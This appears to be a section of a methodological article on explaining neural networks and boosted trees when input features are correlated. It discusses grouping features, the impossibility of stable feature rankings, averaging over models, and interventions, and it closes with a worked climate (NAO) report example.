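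A correlation threshold can also produce poor groups. In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and each has a correlation of 0.7 with x₃. A threshold of 0.5 joins all three because x₃ links the other two. Raising it to 0.8 leaves all three separate, even though x₃ has a VIF of 50. The sum of the three weights is also unstable, with a variance factor of 10. The stable combinations are w₁ + 0.71w₃ and w₂ + 0.71w₃, each with a factor of about 1. Computing cᵀΣ⁻¹c for a proposed total before training shows whether that total is worth reporting.

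Some methods score a group directly. In *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's deviation from its centre by the output's deviation and measure how consistently the products are positive, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a group, they add the products of its members, which reduces double counting. But the method never changes the model's inputs, so it can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is only correlated with the output. For the function f = x₁ with Gaussian inputs correlated at ρ = 0.99, their formula gives x₁ a score of 1 and the unused x₂ a score of 0.9997.

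Even a well-chosen group of distant regions limits what we can claim. If the Pacific and the Indian Ocean form one group, we can find that the tropical oceans matter, but not whether the Indian Ocean does.

### No ranking fits every network

Researchers who want to keep individual features often report a ranking. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, Caraker and colleagues prove that such a ranking cannot have three properties at once:

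- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the larger attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair.

The proof assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j has the larger attribution in one good model and k has the larger attribution in another. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it places j above k for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model has to place k above j, which is a contradiction.

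The argument is correct for any kind of model, including neural networks. But its premise already assumes the disagreement, so the important question is when the premise holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when two features play identical roles in the data. In that case, swapping a model's two inputs produces another model with the same expected loss and the opposite attributions.

If the roles differ, the premise depends on the tolerance. For a linear function whose best weights differ by d, making the weights equal raises the loss by at least d²(1 − ρ)/2. Functions with the opposite order are admitted exactly when the tolerance exceeds this amount. With weights of (1, 0) and ρ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.005. If the tolerance is 6σ²/n, the smallest difference that n samples can detect, and the noise variance σ² is 1, the order remains uncertain until n reaches about 1,200.

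Correlation alone therefore does not make a ranking impossible, despite the phrase "under collinearity" in the preprint's subtitle. In the preprint's loan dataset, some pairs of features correlate at up to 0.86, but no pair is unstable because the features in each pair differ clearly in importance.

### Predictions for boosted trees

The preprint also predicts how unequal the attributions of two correlated features become in boosted trees, which add small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors. Suppose two features with correlation ρ carry the same signal, and chance decides which one the first tree uses. That feature absorbs most of the shared signal. Later trees use the other feature less because it can add only the part that the first cannot predict, which is 1 − ρ² of its variance. If attributions are proportional to the number of splits on a feature, the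 first feature's attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's.

Unlike the impossibility theorem, this ratio rests on added assumptions about how trees choose their splits. The preprint's own measurements of the split counts show that it is far too large at high correlation:

| Trees | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratio | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, one split per tree | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
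| Measured, depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

A correction with a fitted constant of about 0.6 brings the formula close to the measurements for trees with one split, but not for trees of depth 3. Caraker and colleagues describe their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. They checked 305 statements with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and found two contradictions in their original assumptions. The check establishes that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that real trees satisfy those assumptions.

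One study measured how common unstable rankings are by training 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. It counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models reversed the order of at least one particular pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

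Part of that increase probably occurs because datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count. The survey also checked only correlated pairs. Two uncorrelated features of nearly equal importance can swap ranks too, so the 68% doesn't measure how much instability correlation causes.

### Averages and partial orders

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages these values over the models. For each pair of features, it divides the average difference in these values by its standard error, s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the difference across models. If the result is below 1.96, DASH lists the two features as tied.

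The preprint tested this on a breast cancer dataset in which two measures of tumour size, perimeter and area, have a correlation of 0.98. Single models reversed the order of the two about 45% of the time. Averages of 10 models did no better, averages of 25 reversed it 30% of the time, and averages of 50 never did. The last figure is probably an artefact, because the pool contained only 50 models and every average of 50 would use the same ones. By the preprint's formula, about 14% of averages over 50 new models would reverse the order, and it would take about 120 models to bring this down to 5%.

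Whether two features count as tied also depends on how many models someone trains. The average difference between perimeter and area is about 0.15 of its standard deviation across models, so the test statistic is typically 0.75 with 25 models, a tie, and 4.7 with 1,000, a clear ranking. Training more models only gives a more precise estimate of which feature the training procedure tends to favour. A report should therefore give the size of the difference and the share of models that reverse it, as well as the test result.

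Averaging absolute values also mistakenly counts opposing weights as importance. Averaging signed attributions avoids this. The Gradient method, Input × Gradient and SHAP are all linear in the function they explain, so the average of the networks' signed maps is exactly the map of their averaged prediction. A group that forecasts with this averaged prediction therefore has a faithful explanation of its forecast.

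The alternative is to report only what all the networks agree on. A partial order ranks feature j above feature k if every near-equivalent model does, and leaves the pair unranked if the models disagree. Caraker and colleagues credit Laberge and colleagues with observing that feature rankings across near-equivalent models are inherently partial. For linear functions, the threshold d²(1 − ρ)/2 determines which pairs a partial order can rank.

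Averaging over more training runs eventually ranks any pair of features with a real difference in mean attribution, even if 44% of models reverse the order. A partial order can only lose rankings as models are added, because it leaves a pair unranked if even one model reverses the order. It is the safer choice for a claim that should hold for every near-equivalent model, but a single badly trained network can remove all its rankings, so the tolerance has to exclude such networks first. Its rankings are also only as reliable as the search for models that reverse them.

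### Evidence for neural networks

The preprint gives no formula for the ratio of attributions in neural networks. It argues that random initial weights can favour either of two correlated features, and that the theorem applies whenever training makes one of them dominant. It presents an extension to very wide networks as a conjecture.

The experimental evidence comes from 20 small networks trained on the breast cancer data. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 (87%) changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Perimeter and area changed order in 40% of comparisons. Recomputing SHAP 20 times for one fixed network, each time with 50 new background rows, made only 11% of pairs unstable, and perimeter and area never changed order. The instability therefore comes mainly from differences between the networks, not from the explainer.

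These figures cover all pairs, including weakly correlated ones, so they don't isolate the effect of correlation. Caraker and colleagues also generally used a new training/test split for each seed. When they fixed the split for boosted trees, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. The figure for networks may be similarly inflated. The dataset has 569 samples and 30 features, so it provides little evidence about networks that take maps as input.

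The preprint recommends reporting the total for a correlated group, stating how often the order within the group changes, and describing its members as interchangeable. Calling them interchangeable is reasonable for prediction on similar data, but it would be misleading in a report about causes, since changing a tumour's area can have a very different effect from changing a variable that merely correlates with it.

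### What refitting says about the data-generating function

Many researchers treat explanations of a model as evidence about the real process the model represents. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% did this. One of these presented SHAP values as the drivers of hotel guests' satisfaction.

In simulations by Wang and colleagues, explanations were often right on average about the direction and relative strength of the true effects, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. They conclude that high predictive accuracy is necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. Agreement among the explanations of near-equivalent models was a better sign, and it closely tracked how correct the explanations were, particularly about strength. Agreement among the models' predictions was less informative. Even so, Wang and colleagues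 advise using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

In a physical example, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* trains a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard model of chaos. The network explained 99.99% of the variance. The paper also derives reference explanations from the equations, without using the network. The network's explanations could differ most from these references in the states where its forecasts were best.

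A more careful approach is to treat an attribution as a statistical estimate. The researcher defines the target quantity in terms of the data-generating function, such as the change in the expected outcome when x₁ rises by one unit and x₂ stays the same. They then refit the model on many data samples and calculate a confidence interval from the spread of the attributions.

This accounts for random variation, but not for an error that every refit repeats. For example, in the earlier ridge regression with y = x₁ plus noise, ρ = 0.99, 100 samples and the penalty that predicts best, the weights average (0.66, 0.33) over many datasets. With 100 independent datasets, the 95% interval for the weight on x₁ runs from 0.61 to 0.71, which excludes the true value of 1. More datasets would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. In practice, the refits usually come from overlapping resamples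 of a single dataset, so the interval can also be too narrow.

Averaging explanations over many networks does not show which of two correlated features drives the outcome. If half the networks rely entirely on x₁ and half on x₂, the average splits the credit equally, whichever feature is the true driver. The average describes what the training procedure produces on such data. It equals the true effect only if the procedure has no systematic bias that the data fail to correct, and a sample of networks cannot establish that.

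### Evidence that can identify a driver

An intervention can separate two correlated features, provided they don't keep moving together. Suppose an experimenter raises x₁ by one unit and x₂ follows by r units. If only x₁ drives the outcome, with an effect of 1 per unit, the outcome rises by 1. If only x₂ does, with the same effect, it rises by r. These predictions differ by 1 − r, so the number of trials needed to distinguish them grows as 1/(1 − r)². With a noise variance of 1, a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, a formula from Caraker and colleagues gives about 7 trials if x₂ doesn't move and about 62,000 if r = 0.99. An analysis that also records x₂ in each trial can need fewer.

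For the NAO, this means running one climate simulation with a warm Pacific and a normal Indian Ocean, and another with the reverse. The design depends on whether the claim is about the Pacific's direct effect or its total effect. The Pacific may also affect pressure over the Atlantic indirectly, by warming the Indian Ocean. Holding the Indian Ocean at normal temperatures removes that path and measures only the direct effect, while letting the Indian Ocean respond measures the total effect. Both are legitimate answers to what the Pacific does, and they can differ a lot.

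If no simulation is available, the trained networks can help find the years that best distinguish the two oceans' effects. For each year, one can compute the difference between the predictions of a network that relies on the Pacific and one that relies on the Indian Ocean. The years with the largest differences are the most useful test, as long as neither network was trained on them.

Physical knowledge can also narrow the choice. In the example with y = x₁, ρ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.02, the weight on x₁ can be anything from about 0 to 2. Suppose theory establishes that increasing either feature cannot lower the outcome. Neither weight can then be negative, which rules out solutions such as (2, −1) and limits the weight on x₁ to between 0 and 1.14. This nearly halves the range, but (0, 1) remains, so the constraint doesn't identify which feature drives the outcome. A constraint reduces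 the spread just as a penalty does, and it will produce the same false agreement if the theory behind it is wrong. Its advantage over a penalty is that researchers can check the theory independently.

### Dropping correlated inputs

A common recommendation is to remove inputs with a high VIF before training. This makes the explanation stable. With two features at ρ = 0.99, dropping one reduces the variance of the other's weight by a factor of 50. But if the true weights are β₁ and β₂, the remaining feature gets a weight of β₁ + ρβ₂, which includes the dropped feature's effect.

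The choice of which feature to drop also determines which input appears to explain the output. When y = x₁, a researcher who removes x₂ finds that x₁ explains everything, but one who removes x₁ finds a stable, reproducible effect of x₂ and an R² of 0.98. Retraining would not reveal the mistake. A report on the reduced model should therefore list the discarded inputs next to the retained one that stands in for them. Caraker and colleagues add that removing features changes the predictions and may discard useful information.

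On gridded data, the VIF gives little guidance. If there are more cells than samples, other cells can usually reproduce each cell's values exactly on the training data, so every VIF is infinite. This would be true of the NAO network, with its 91,800 inputs and 168 samples. Where VIFs are finite, almost all are high because neighbouring cells are correlated, and a strict threshold would leave scattered cells whose positions depend on the order of removal.

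Retraining the network without each input in turn is also impractical. FogNet takes over two hours to train, so by the fog study's estimate, testing all 393,216 inputs this way would take more than 786,432 hours, or about 90 years. The results would be misleading too, because a retrained network can use a neighboring cell in place of the missing one. Removing whole regions is still feasible.

Another option is to replace the maps with a few uncorrelated patterns, such as the leading empirical orthogonal functions. The weights on these patterns are stable, but a pattern can cover several oceans. Translating the weights back to the map spreads them across all the cells that vary together. With two features and y = x₁, keeping only the pattern (x₁ + x₂)/√2 always gives the original features weights of (0.5, 0.5). Reducing the inputs this way amounts to grouping them and supports the same kind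 of claim about totals.

### A worked report

An invented study of the NAO has 168 independent samples. Its inputs are two temperature indices, one for the tropical Pacific and one for the Indian Ocean, with a correlation of 0.95. All variables have a variance of 1. The trained networks are close to linear, so the least-squares formulas apply. Together, the two indices explain 24.5% of the NAO's variance.

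| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the Pacific | 0.35 | −0.07 to 0.77 |
| Weight of the Indian Ocean | 0.15 | −0.27 to 0.57 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Pacific minus Indian Ocean | 0.20 | −0.63 to 1.03 |

The researchers also retrain the network with 30 seeds, and 27 of the networks rely more on the Pacific. A network without the Pacific index explains 23.3% of the variance.

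This evidence supports the sentence "When both oceans were one standard deviation warmer than normal, the NAO index was on average 0.50 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.37 to 0.63), but the data do not show how much each ocean contributed." The researchers can add that 27 of 30 networks relied more on the Pacific, as long as they present this as a result about the networks.

These results do not support the claim that the tropical Pacific is the main driver of the early-winter NAO. The interval for the difference between the oceans includes zero and extends far on both sides of it. The agreement of 27 networks doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they all trained on the same 168 samples. Leaving out the Pacific lowers the explained variance by only 1.2 percentage points, so the Indian Ocean index can replace it almost completely. A third influence that warms both oceans and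 also acts on the Atlantic could produce every number in the table.

Suppose the researchers then warm each ocean separately in a climate model, and the NAO responds clearly to the Pacific but hardly at all to the Indian Ocean. They could write that, in this model, warming the Pacific alone shifts the early-winter NAO more than warming the Indian Ocean alone does. To extend the claim to the real Atlantic, they would still need to show that the model represents both connections realistically.
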